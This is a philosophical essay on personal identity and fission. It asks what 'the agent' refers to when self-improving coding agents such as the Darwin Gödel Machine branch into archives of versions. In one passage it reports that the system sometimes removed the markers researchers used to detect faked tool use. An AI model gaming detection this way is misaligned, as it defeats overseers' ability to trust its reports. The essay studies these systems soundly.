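# Fission cases and the identity of self-modified coding agents that branch

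## How one coding agent becomes an archive of agents

In the philosophy of personal identity, fission is a case in which one thing is continuous with two or more later things in the way that normally counts as survival. The usual example is a person who divides into two people, each with the original's memories and character. Philosophers disagree about whether the original person is one of the two, both, or neither.

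A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, including new versions of its own code. Some systems keep every working version and let any of them produce more, so a run that starts with one agent ends with a branching tree of versions. People who report on these runs still write that "the agent" improved itself, and ask whether it kept its values. It is unclear what "the agent" refers to here, and the problem is similar enough to that of the divided person that the philosophical literature may help.

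In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues described one such system, the DGM. They made it public in May 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not practical to find, so the DGM instead tests each rewrite on programming tasks and, as in Darwinian evolution, keeps many variants at once.

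### What an edit can change

Zhang and colleagues define a coding agent as a single system, a code repository that runs on a pretrained language model and can read, write and execute code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly divide agents in general into a model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. They distinguish methods of self-improvement by which of the two each method changes.

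In the DGM only the scaffold changes. The root agent, which starts the run, has only a tool for running shell commands, a tool for displaying or overwriting whole files, and one prompt that states the task. One edit on the way to the best agent let the file tool show a chosen range of lines. A later edit to the resulting file replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one exact string for another and fails if the string is missing or occurs twice. Another edit made the agent start again, up to three attempts in all, if its proposed fix is empty or touches only test files.

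The language model is frozen, so no edit changes its weights. In the main experiment, every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), both when it edited code and when it took the tests. Zhang and colleagues later ran the finished scaffolds with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the root's code solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the best agent's code solved 59.5%, so a good part of the gain evidently comes from the scaffold and carries over to a different model.

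Here, a node in the tree means one archived version of the agent, which is a fixed code repository run with a language model. A score belongs to the repository and model together. In a second experiment, on a set of programming exercises called Polyglot, the repositories ran on Claude while editing and on OpenAI's o3-mini while being tested, so the phrase "the agent that made the edit got this score" needs some care.

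The outer loop is the other thing that edits cannot change. This program chooses which node to modify next, tests the results and maintains the archive, the stored collection of working nodes. Zhang and colleagues fixed the loop in advance and left its modification to future work. In the public code repository for the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the loop starts from DGM_outer.py, and the root's main implementation is in a separate file, coding_agent.py.

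### One turn of the loop

Each iteration begins when the outer loop picks a parent from the archive. According to the paper's main text, the parent then analyses its own test logs to find what is wrong and proposes the next feature to build. According to the appendix, however, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did the diagnosis when the system was actually run. It received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the faulty fix and the hidden tests that the fix had failed, and it had to return one general improvement, written in the style of a GitHub issue.

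Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental obstacle to a version in which the parent does this work alone. They also checked logs and code changes by hand for signs that answers to the hidden tests had leaked into the agents, and found none. Still, the term "self-improvement" slightly overstates the parent's role at this step. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), sorts such systems by who forms the changes. It puts the DGM under "Joint" and reserves "Self" for systems in which the agent produces its changes alone.

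The parent now receives the issue as an ordinary programming task, except that the repository to be fixed holds its own code. The paper's pseudocode has one line for this:

`c ← p.modify(p)`

The parent p occurs twice, as both the modifier and the thing modified. The result is named c, for child. The parent changes a copy of its own code to produce the child, so p stays in the archive with its old code and score, and the outer loop can pick it again on the next turn. Each such act is an edit, usually called "self-modification", though no node in the archive ever changes.

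Each child is then tested in stages, because testing costs money. It first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit a codebase. Children that pass attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, the benchmark in the main experiment, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

A child agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, an ability it needs to produce children of its own. The loop discards all other children. A child does not have to outscore its parent. Zhang and colleagues want mediocre agents in the archive because a later edit may need a feature that does not improve the score today.

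Since each child has exactly one parent, the archive forms a tree. A line of descent is the chain of nodes from the root to one later node. A clade, a term from biology, is a node and all its descendants.

### How the loop picks a parent

A system that always modified its best node would grow mostly in one direction. The DGM's outer loop draws parents at random, with odds that favour high scores and count against nodes that already have many children. Each node gets a weight:

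weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and "working children" are those that can still edit code. The first factor is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around a score of 0.5. The second factor divides the weight by two after one working child, by three after two, and so on. A node's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

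Take an archive with three nodes. One scores 20% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.047. Another scores 40% and has three; the curve gives it 0.269, and dividing by four leaves 0.067. The last scores 50%, has no children and gets 0.5. The weights add up to about 0.615, which makes the chances roughly 8%, 11% and 81%. Had the node at 40% been childless, its chance would have been 33%. No node's chance ever falls to zero unless it has a perfect score, in which case the loop leaves it alone. (A successor system, which Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, introduced, lets the performance of a node's descendants guide the choice of branch.)

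This report uses a small invented run as an example from here on. The root, R, scores 30% and produces two children, A with 20% and B with 40%. A produces F, which also scores 20%. B produces C with 45%, D with 40% and E with 29%. Under the DGM's rule, the odds for the next turn would be as follows.

| Node | Parent | Score (%) | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 30 | 2 | 4% |
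| A | R | 20 | 1 | 3% |
| B | R | 40 | 3 | 7% |
| C | B | 45 | 0 | 40% |
| D | B | 40 | 0 | 29% |
| E | B | 29 | 0 | 12% |
| F | A | 20 | 0 | 5% |

C is the best variant, the node with the highest measured score at the time. The clade of B consists of B, C, D and E, and the line of descent to C runs from R through B. D has the same score as B but is four times as likely to be the next parent, because B has already produced children. R is unlikely to be chosen but remains eligible. The next edit could still start from R, the root, which would then have a third child younger than its grandchildren.

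### The run on SWE-bench

SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had filtered for solvable tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems OpenAI audited were flawed, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark. These findings affect how to interpret a score of 50%, but not the question of which agent the score belongs to.

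The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Each of its 80 iterations generated one new agent, and 51.3% of the new agents (41 of 80) could edit code, so the finished archive should hold about 42 nodes, including the root. The root scored 20.0%. The best node scored 50.0%, compared with 39.0% in a reduced version where the root did all the editing and 23.0% in one without an archive.

The tree was lopsided, and Zhang and colleagues single out node 24 as the base for many later innovations. On the line of descent to the winning agent, the nodes created at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but each led to a node that beat all earlier ones. A procedure that discarded every child worse than its parent would have ended this line at either point.

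Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping an archive, and the comparison with the reduced versions supports them. The exact shape of the tree deserves less weight because it comes from a single run on this benchmark. They repeated the Polyglot experiment three times, and the final scores were close together. Some of the dips may also be noise. With 60 tasks and a true success rate near 40%, chance alone moves a score by about six percentage points in either direction, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call the measurements noisy. A node can therefore score below its parent, or score highest of all, partly by luck.

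### What went from 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the DGM "automatically improves itself from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench". In their results section, "the coding agent's performance" increases from 20.0% to 50.0%. A few sentences later, they write that on Polyglot "the DGM improves the coding agent", using different names for the improver and what it improves. Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, calls the DGM "a self-improving coding agent" in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, and elsewhere in it describes the DGM as a search for a growing library of agents.

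The two scores are undisputed, but they belong to different nodes. Node 0, the root, scored 20.0%, and a node created during the run scored 50.0%. If "the DGM" means the whole system, including the outer loop, it is hard to say that it had a score at all, because the benchmark tests one node at a time. The whole system also did not modify every part of itself, since the paper's definition of self-improvement covers an agent's code but not the process that selects parents and maintains the archive.

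The same thing happens with conduct. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. Sakana AI reports that the DGM often provided real solutions but in some cases removed the markers the researchers used to detect the pretence. Both reports can be true because they are about different nodes, so whether "the DGM" cheated depends on what the name refers to.

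Making the question exact requires separating two meanings of "the same". Numerical identity is the relation that each thing has only to itself. Qualitative identity is likeness, and it comes in degrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs, and two poodles are more alike, but they are still two dogs. This is easy to forget with software because copies of a program can be exactly alike. When B starts work on the edit that will produce C, there are two repositories with the same text, B's own and the copy. They are still two repositories, and the edit changes only one of them. Equal scores are even weaker evidence of identity, since B and D both solve 40% of the tasks with different code.

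Numerical identity also obeys Leibniz's Law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* describes as the principle that identical objects cannot differ in any respect. The law allows for change, since one person can be short at five and tall at twenty, but one thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time. At the end of the run on SWE-bench, the archive holds both the root's repository, which can only overwrite whole files, and the best node's repository, which can replace a single string. They differ at the same moment, so they are two nodes. It does not follow that they are two agents. Perhaps nodes can be stages of one agent, much as a child at five and a woman at twenty may be stages in one person's life.

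"The same" also has a looser sense, which is not the one at issue here. People say that someone whose character has changed dramatically is no longer the same person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out, this takes for granted that she still exists and means that she has become a different sort of person. "It is still the same agent after all those edits" can likewise be a remark about dispositions or style. Whether the agent from the start of the run still exists, and which of the later things it is, are questions about numerical identity.

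Applied to the seven-node archive, the paper's claim would be that the agent improved itself from 30% to 45%. If an agent is a node, no agent did that, because R stays at 30% and C scored 45% from its first full test. If an agent is a line of descent, the line from R through B to C rose from 30% to 45%, but the line from R through A to F fell to 20% and stayed there. If the agent is the whole tree, it contains both the 45% and the 20%. If "the agent" means whichever node is currently best, the phrase referred first to R, then to B and then to C without any node having improved, just as "the tallest building in the city" can come to refer to a new tower without any building having grown.

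## The fission argument and how an archive differs from a divided person

Most discussions of fission go back to a case that the philosopher David Wiggins published in 1967. Derek Parfit based a general argument about survival on this case in *Personal Identity* (1971) and developed the argument at length in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In the chapter *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit builds up to the fission case in steps. Suppose surgeons move a person's brain into another body, and whoever wakes up has her character and seems to remember her life. Most people would agree, after some thought, that she has survived and has a new body. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled half the brain. So she should survive if surgeons transplant one half of her brain and destroy the other. In the fission case, surgeons transplant each half into a different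 body, and two people wake up who both believe they are her.

Parfit concedes that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain, but he considers this a merely technical obstacle because the strangest part of the case has already happened. When surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres of some epilepsy patients, the patients seemed to have two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit also quotes W. V. Quine, who was more sceptical of such cases and thought that words may have no logical force beyond what past needs gave them. Coding agents really do branch, but a version of Quine's worry still applies. Until recently nobody needed a rule for counting such agents, so ordinary usage may not contain one.

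### The argument and the replies to it

Moyer (2007), in *The Paradox of Fission*, calls the original person Adam and the two who wake up Cain and Abel. With these names, the argument needs four premises:

1. Anyone who is continuous with Adam in body and mind, in the way that each half-brain recipient is, is Adam.
2. Cain and Abel are both continuous with Adam in that way.
3. Cain and Abel are two people.
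4. Identity is symmetric (if x is y, then y is x) and transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z).

The first two premises imply that Cain is Adam and that Abel is Adam. By symmetry, Adam is Abel, and then by transitivity, Cain is Abel. But Cain and Abel are two people, who could live in different cities and know nothing of each other. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout *Parfit on Personal Identity* mentions only transitivity here, but the step from "Abel is Adam" to "Adam is Abel" also needs symmetry.

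So at least one of the argument's assumptions has to be rejected. Moyer surveys the replies of Parfit, Roderick Chisholm, David Lewis, Douglas Ehring and Mark Johnston, none of whom rejects the logic of identity.

| Reply | What becomes of Adam | What the reply gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit, in 1984 | He is neither Cain nor Abel | That continuity is enough for identity, even when it branches |
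| Chisholm | He is one of them, but nobody knows which | That continuity is enough for identity, since both have it and only one is Adam |
| Lewis | "Adam" was a name for two people who shared a body | That there was one person before the operation |
| Ehring | He is both, because Cain and Abel are one person | That the successors are two people |
| Johnston | There is no fact of the matter | That the concept of a person applies to the case |

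Moyer's summary of Parfit fits the 1984 book but not the 1971 paper. In the paper, Parfit wrote that if "Will I survive?" just means "Will someone be the same person as me?", the least unsatisfactory answer is that the person who divides survives with two bodies and a divided mind. It seemed absurd to him to say that this person is neither of the two resulting people, because that would make the operation a kind of death. He preferred to say that one person can survive as two without being identical to either. In the book, he still denied that dividing is like dying, but he now thought that "neither" is the best description and that it does no harm once people stop treating the loss of identity as a disaster.

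The problem with Chisholm's reply is that the two halves of the brain are exactly alike, and so, at first, are the two people. Parfit asks what could make Adam one of them rather than the other. The only kind of answer he can think of is a soul, or something like it, that exists apart from the brain and body and goes to only one of the two people. Performing the operation would not settle the question, because both people would sincerely claim to be Adam.

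Ehring's reply is stronger than it may seem. Parfit allows that one person could have a divided mind for a while. He imagines a student who separates his hemispheres for ten minutes during an exam, tries a different calculation with each, and then reunites them. But Cain and Abel have separate bodies and never reunite. They might meet as strangers after many years and play tennis, and it is hard to believe that one person would be on both sides of the net. Nodes in an archive never reunite either, because each has only one parent.

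Lewis keeps the premises about continuity but must accept an extra person before the operation. Parfit (1976) and Moyer both describe his view as one in which two persons overlap and share their initial stages.

Moyer himself holds that Adam is a branching person, someone with two futures. Strictly speaking, this makes Adam a third thing, identical to neither Cain nor Abel. Moyer argues that when people say "the same person" they usually mean a relation weaker than strict identity, one that holds relative to a time, so they can call Adam one person before the operation and speak of two afterwards without contradicting themselves. On his account, "Adam will visit London" is true if either Cain or Abel goes there.

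### Relation R and what matters in survival

Parfit's reply depends on a relation that resembles identity but can branch. In *Reasons and Persons*, he starts from direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait also counts as a connection. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections and comes in degrees. It is strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many connections as in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

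Strong connectedness is not transitive. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was then strongly connected to himself the day before, but he has few direct connections to himself twenty years ago. Continuity is transitive, since chains can be joined end to end. Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. (The letter has nothing to do with the root R in the example.)

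Philosophers can disagree about what counts as the right kind of cause. A narrow reading allows only the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. A wide reading allows any reliable cause, such as a machine that records a brain and builds an exact copy, and the widest reading allows any cause at all. Parfit accepts the widest reading for the question of what matters. He compares an unreliable cause to a medical treatment that usually fails but sometimes cures the patient completely. When the treatment works, the cure is as good as any other.

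In ordinary life R holds between one person now and one person later, and people can express this by calling them the same person. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, gives the resulting view as a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between one earlier person and only one later person. In fission, R holds between one earlier person and two later people, so U is missing and there is no identity. Parfit (1993) concludes that identity cannot be what matters in survival, because identity is one-one and what matters need not be.

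The argument depends mainly on its middle step, which Parfit defends by arguing that Adam's relation to Cain lacks nothing that ordinary survival contains. If Abel had never woken up, everyone would say that Adam had survived as Cain, and Abel's waking up takes nothing away from Cain. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug that could double his remaining years would be death, except that in division the extra years run side by side.

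Brueckner objected that Parfit assumes his conclusion that R is what matters. Parfit answered that the middle step rests on the fission case itself, which he had discussed before using it as a premise. Moyer's objection is harder to dismiss. He thinks it cannot be rational for him to value another person's writing his book or loving his wife as much as doing these things himself, however closely that person resembles him. Parfit admits some losses. Both successors would want to write the same book, which would be pointless, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. He thinks these losses are small compared with death. The central disagreement is over whether uniqueness could have great value of its own. Parfit denies this because he thinks what matters most must lie in the relation between the earlier and the later person, which the presence of a third person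 does not alter. A reader who rejects this principle can accept the whole fission argument and still hold that identity matters a great deal.

If Parfit is right, many of the practical implications of identity depend on R. He quotes Wiggins's remark that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission."

*Personal Identity* describes the closest thing in this literature to an archive, a family of imaginary beings. They are like humans except that they reproduce by dividing repeatedly, so their histories form a tree. Parfit calls the later individuals "descendant selves" of the earlier ones. The first being is as close to its immediate successors as a person today is to herself tomorrow, and as distant from those far down the tree as she is from a great-great-grandson. In a footnote, Parfit adds that a chain of continuity must run in one direction of time, so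 two siblings are each continuous with their parent but not with each other.

### The parent remains

In Parfit's tree, a being's branch ends when it divides, but in an archive the parent remains unchanged and can be selected as a parent again. This is more like budding in yeast, where a cell grows a daughter and carries on, than like an amoeba's division.

Parfit's Branch-Line Case is also of this kind. A traveller has often gone to Mars by teletransporter, a machine that destroys his brain and body on Earth while recording them, then builds an exact replica on Mars from new matter. One day, a new scanner records him without destroying him, but it damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He talks by video link to his replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book.

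The replica seems to the traveller to be clearly someone else, since it feels nothing when he pinches himself. Parfit nevertheless argues that the relation between them contains almost everything that matters in survival, because their lives overlap only briefly. He admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. But he thinks that if the replica had already lived its own life for forty years, its outliving the original would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

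The Branch-Line Case changes the problem when applied to an archive. When a person divides, the original is gone and two equally good candidates remain, but after B produces C, one candidate is B itself, unchanged. We don't need a theory of personal identity to tell which node is B afterwards, and we would need a special reason to say that B has moved into C.

A single child is also enough to produce a contradiction. If continuity between parent and child were enough to make them the same thing, B would be C, and one thing would solve 40% and 45% of the tasks at the same time. The argument about Cain and Abel required two successors and the transitivity of identity to reach a contradiction.

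Parfit's "neither" has an implausible result here if any reliable cause will do. R then branches as soon as the root has its first child, because both the remaining root and the new child are continuous with the earlier root. A rule that forbids branching would imply that the root ceased to exist at that moment, even though its code had not changed. The narrow reading avoids this by counting only the normal cause of continuity, which for a program is presumably that its files stay unchanged. The version of the rule in *Personal Identity* also avoids it, because it treats unbranched continuity as one sufficient condition for identity and leaves open that sameness of body may be sufficient too.

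The length of the overlap matters less for nodes than for people. Forty years matter for the traveller because his replica changes during them. B and C may stay in the archive together for the rest of the run, but neither changes, and all the difference between them came from one edit. The equivalent of the forty years would be a long series of edits between one node and a distant descendant.

The part of Parfit's conclusion that still applies is that a successor can inherit nearly everything from an original without being the original. But he meant his conclusion to console someone about to die, and B is not about to end, so it is easy to say whether B survives the edit. It is harder to say whether B and C both belong to some larger thing that deserves the name "the agent".

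### Different times and different children

The halves of Adam's brain leave at the same time and from the same state, but B produces C, D and E in different iterations of the loop. In the SWE-bench run, the DGM worked on two iterations in parallel, so it could in principle have been creating two children of one parent at once, but usually they would come one after the other.

Parfit also considers delayed copies. In one case, the machine destroys the traveller on Earth and sends his blueprint both to Mars and to Io, a moon of Jupiter, where scientists build their replica later. A rule against branching implies that the traveller wakes up on Mars and then ceases to exist when the replica on Io wakes up, although the people around him on Mars notice no change. Parfit takes this as a further sign that identity, under such a rule, cannot be what matters.

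The delay does not affect the fission argument. If B's relation to C were enough for identity, its relation to D a week later would be too, and C and D would again be one thing. The delay matters even less for nodes than for people. Copies of a person made at thirty and at seventy would be very different, but B does not change, so D starts from the same text as C did, however many turns later. Birth order could in theory serve as a tie-breaker, but a poor one. If the agent continued as the firstborn and the root in the example produced A before B, the agent would follow the branch that falls to 20% and stays there, which is surely not what anyone means when they report that the agent improved.

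The differences between the children matter more. The objection to saying that Adam is Cain rather than Abel was that nothing distinguishes Cain from Abel. C, D and E differ from the start in both code and score. These differences could be grounds for identifying the parent with one child rather than the others, and a reply like Chisholm's would no longer need a soul to settle which one.

It would still need a reason for picking one fact over another. The child with the highest score may also be the one whose code the edit changed most, and then performance and resemblance to the parent would point to different children. The scores are also noisy, and a second round of tests might reverse the order of C and D. The children lack the symmetry that made the human case so puzzling, but the choice between them may be arbitrary.

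### Missing memories and a shared model

Cain and Abel both seem to remember Adam's life. Parfit calls such states quasi-memories, which are like memories except that the experience may have been someone else's. They are the most familiar part of Relation R, and nodes in the archive may have none. The DGM's root agent starts each task from a single prompt, and nothing in its design stores what happened in earlier runs. An edit could add that storage, and the edited agent's descendants would then resemble Parfit's cases more closely.

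Lack of memory does not by itself rule out Relation R. Parfit holds, against John Locke, that a person can continue to exist through complete amnesia if enough other continuities remain, such as those of character. But lack of memory does remove one way to distinguish a node's relation to its child from its relation to itself in a later run, since neither B nor C remembers B writing C.

Parfit describes sleeping pills that cause people to forget the last part of the evening. Someone who takes one and then solves a problem that has been worrying him won't remember the solution in the morning, so he has to write himself a letter, as Parfit once did. A node without a memory store is in the same position on every run. When B works out how to improve its code, the only lasting results are the changes it makes to its copy, C, and whatever logs the outer loop keeps. C has the benefit of that run,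 while B starts its next run from its old code. In this one respect C continues B's work better than B does, which gives some support to the view that the agent lives on in its modified copies.

The frozen model has no counterpart in the human case. All the nodes in the SWE-bench run shared one, so much of their knowledge and many of their habits would have been alike whatever the edits did. The shared model can help explain why parent and child resemble each other, but it cannot make them parent and child. A coding agent that someone else had written for the same model, with no ancestor in the archive, would share those habits too. If sharing a model were enough for identity, that agent would be the same agent as B.

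The model can change too, as it did in the Polyglot experiment, where nodes switched models between editing and testing. Each switch would replace the agent if its identity depended on the model. If its identity depended on the scaffold instead, it would remain the same agent but might behave quite differently.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that makes many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith as she is at one time. The replicas would be different tokens, or instances, of one type of person, as performances of *Figaro* are instances of one opera. Two runs of B with the same model are tokens of one type in this sense, but C and D are not, because the edits have changed them. As the Mary Smiths have different experiences, they become what Williams, quoted by Parfit, calls "copies which are increasingly blurred or written over". In an archive the copies are literally written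 over, but this happens when they are edited, not while the nodes run.

### What could take the place of Relation R

Parfit's claim about what matters concerns a person's reasons to care about her own future. Nothing about an archive shows that a node has such a future to care about. But people also use judgments of identity to decide what to credit to an agent or what to expect of it. A relation like R could be useful for these purposes without assuming anything about a node's interests. If we discover that B faked the use of a tool, we have a reason to inspect C, D and E, whether or not they are the same agent as B. There are three obvious candidates for the relation.

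Shared code is the easiest to measure. After a modest edit, most of the child's text is still the parent's. Like connectedness, the overlap comes in degrees, and it can shrink over a long series of edits until a node has little in common with the root. However, overlap is symmetric, and it also holds between siblings. C and D may both share nine tenths of their code with B and nearly as much with each other. Two programmers could also write the same code independently. To exclude this, we would have to require that the child has the code because it was copied from the parent, which is Parfit's demand for the right kind of cause.

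Shared dispositions are closer to what Parfit meant by continuity of character. They would be judged by how a node behaves, for instance whether it tries again after an empty fix or reports that it has not run the tests. This seems the right test of whether values persisted. But the size of a code change may not match its effect on dispositions, since a one-line change to a prompt might alter a node's behavior throughout and a complete rewrite might leave it the same. The frozen model also makes unrelated agents behave alike, so here too similarity would not be enough without descent.

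The remaining candidate is authorship, the relation of having been written by the parent. It runs in one direction, as Parfit thought continuity must, and it does not link siblings. It also has a rough equivalent in his account. Someone about to divide could form what he calls a quasi-intention that one successor should travel the world and the other stay at home, and each would wake up with the intention already in place. Parfit points out that they might change their minds, as anyone might about their own intentions. B can put an instruction into C's prompt in much the same way. C will run with it, and so will C's descendants until an edit removes it.

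Authorship alone, though, is not enough for survival, since a coding agent that writes a calendar app does not survive as the app. It is also not always clear who the author is. In the DGM, a separate model proposed the improvement that the parent then carried out. In the reduced version that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, the root's code did all the editing, so a node's code came from its parent but its author was the root. Tracing descent by shared code would give such a run the usual tree of children, grandchildren and so on, while tracing it by authorship would make every other node a child of the root.

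The best candidate is probably a combination, in which a child keeps most of its parent's code and dispositions because it descends from the parent. The threshold for "most" would have to be chosen, just as Parfit chose half the normal number of connections. This relation would hold to different degrees from B to C, from B to D and from the root to all of them. It could support much of what people want to say about agents that modify themselves. In the DGM variant without an archive, each edit started from the latest version, so the relation never branched and could even support the claim that one agent kept changing.

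The fission argument applies to an archive whichever relation we choose. The relation can hold only from parent to child and leave siblings unconnected, but identity is symmetric and transitive. If B's continuity with each child were enough for identity, C and D would both be identical to B and therefore to each other, although one scores 45% and the other 40%. The same reasoning would identify F with A, the root and C, and eventually all seven nodes with one another. Anyone who holds that an agent persists through its edits must therefore either deny that this continuity is enough for identity, or treat the nodes as stages or parts of something larger rather than as agents.

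## The view that every node is a separate agent

The simplest way to avoid this contradiction is to deny that an agent persists through its edits. On the node view, each archived version is a separate agent, and an edit makes a new agent without changing the old one. The example archive therefore holds seven agents.

Some language in the literature already fits this view. Zhang and colleagues write in the caption to their diagram of the archive that "each node represents a coding agent", and elsewhere that parents "self-modify and branch off to produce new agents". If the node view is right, parents do produce new agents but do not modify themselves.

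### Two scores at one time

The main argument for the view is that a parent and its child exist at the same time with different scores. One thing cannot solve both 40% and 45% of the same tasks at once, so B and C are two things. If the things that have these scores are agents, B and C are two agents.

Only the last step is open to serious dispute. Someone might say that one large agent solves 40% at B and 45% at C, just as a house can be warm in the kitchen and cold in the bedroom. B and C would still be different things, but the word "agent" would be reserved for something bigger that has both as parts. A good reply is that Zhang and colleagues define a coding agent by its ability to read, write and execute code. B and C each do this whenever they run, but the two together have never attempted a task.

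The argument relies only on the principle that a thing cannot differ from itself, which applies equally to two drafts of a contract. It needs no theory of persons, whereas the puzzle about Cain and Abel depended on a claim about which kind of continuity makes someone survive. A reader who rejects everything Parfit wrote about memory and character can still accept the principle, and it applies whether or not coding agents have minds.

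The argument works just as well with "contains this function" in place of "solves 45% of the tasks", and a property of the code is a better choice than a noisy score. If the outer loop tested B twice and got two different results, nobody would conclude that there were two Bs. The code also distinguishes B from D, which have the same score.

### Making a successor and rewriting oneself

On the node view, "self-modification" is the wrong term for what happens in the DGM, because B creates a successor from a modified copy of its own code and remains unchanged itself.

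The DGM variant without an archive is a harder case for this view. Its outer loop stores a single agent and replaces it with its child once the child has shown that it can edit code. Parent and child coexist while the child is tested, so the argument from coexistence applies during that period. But many text editors also write a new file before deleting the old one, and we don't say that the user has written a second document. When only one version survives each turn, saying that one agent has changed is about as natural as saying that a new agent has replaced it.

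A clearer contrast is a program that rewrites itself while it is running. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built one in *Gödel Agent* using monkey patching, which replaces parts of a running program in memory. The agent reads its own code from memory, measures how well its current method works, has a language model write new code and puts that code into memory. It then calls its main function again. The agent can also change the code that does the rewriting.

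New code takes effect only after the current execution has finished. The process therefore runs the old code first and the new code later, and no parent remains in an archive. This is consistent with Leibniz's Law, just as a child's growth is, so "self-modification" is the right word here.

When a child in the DGM could not edit code, the outer loop discarded it without harming the parent. Gödel Agent had no unmodified parent to return to. It stopped unexpectedly in 4 of 100 trials on a set of maths problems, typically after changing the part of its code that made further improvement possible. Its performance dropped temporarily in 92 trials and finished below the starting level in 14. Yin and colleagues note that it could sometimes return to an earlier algorithm when performance fell, but it had to do this itself.

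*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another agent that evolves during a task, though it is a less clear example. The agent starts with about 100 lines of code and access only to shell commands. After each step, it receives a prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. For a problem involving MARC files, which store publication records, it wrote a script that displayed their contents in readable form. It can revise such tools as it works, but the loop that calls the model stays the same.

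Whether Live-SWE-agent modifies itself depends on whether its tools are part of it. Xia and colleagues write that the agent evolves its own scaffold, but also that the mechanism leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged. In the DGM, the tools are clearly part of the agent because they belong to the repository that defines it. By the same standard, Live-SWE-agent changes itself, but only by adding to a fixed core. When the task ends, the system discards the evolved agent and starts the next task from the original code.

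### Stored text and its runs

Gödel Agent can change because it is a running process, whereas a node in an archive is stored text that the outer loop runs many times. Suppose node B attempted 60 tasks and later produced C, D and E. That makes at least 63 runs, one for each task and one for each edit. B is one agent if the agent is the text, but at least 63 agents if every run is an agent.

Treating the runs as the agents has some merit, since only a run, and not the text on disk, can open a file or make a mistake. But then no agent scored 40%, because each of the 60 runs attempted one task and either solved it or failed. The run that wrote C took no part in the test, and a different run wrote each of C, D and E.

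Live-SWE-agent makes this problem worse. Xia and colleagues had it submit one solution for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and with Claude 4.5 Sonnet it solved 75.4%. In a smaller experiment on 50 of these tasks, it made an average of 3.28 tools per task. The 75.4% therefore summarizes 500 runs that could each have built different tools, and is not the score of any one set of tools.

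The best reply for the node view is that an archived agent is the text together with its model, and that this same agent acts in each run. Scores, parents and chances of selection belong to the stored version, and nothing carries over from one run to the next unless an edit has added a memory. This reply would be less convincing for Gödel Agent, where changes build up within a process. Yin and colleagues ran six independent rounds of self-improvement for each benchmark, all from the same starting method. It seems better to count six agents for each benchmark, since each could end up with different code.

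Lasting memory would weaken this reply. If an edit gave B a memory, B might behave differently after 60 tasks even though its code was the same. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a design for agents that maintain and reproduce themselves, covers this case by defining an individual as a description and a ledger, which is a permanent record of the messages and changes the individual has been through. Anything held only in working memory does not count, so a Dalek is still the same individual after a restart. Two machines with the same description but different ledgers would be two individuals.

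In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) goes further and treats the record itself as the agent. In his system, a program reconstructs the agent's current state from a log of everything that has happened, including changes to its own rules. Both proposals are designers' choices about how to build agents, so they are weak evidence about what a DGM node is, but they do show that the text and the run are not the only candidates. For a node without memory, adding its history to the definition would make little difference, because the history has no effect on how the node runs.

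### Edits of a single character

One of the DGM's edits allowed an agent up to three attempts at a task. Changing that limit from 3 to 1 could take a single character and would alter how the agent works. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment can also take a single character but would probably not affect the agent's behavior. On the node view, either edit produces a new agent, which seems to make new agents too easy to create.

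An obvious remedy is to count a child as the same agent as its parent if it keeps at least 95% of the parent's lines. Suppose each edit replaces 4% of the lines at random. Every child is then the same agent as its parent, and because identity is transitive, the node produced by the 50th edit is the same agent as the root. But that node keeps only about 13% of the root's lines (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13), so comparing the two directly makes them different agents. A stricter threshold leads to the same contradiction over a longer chain of smaller edits.

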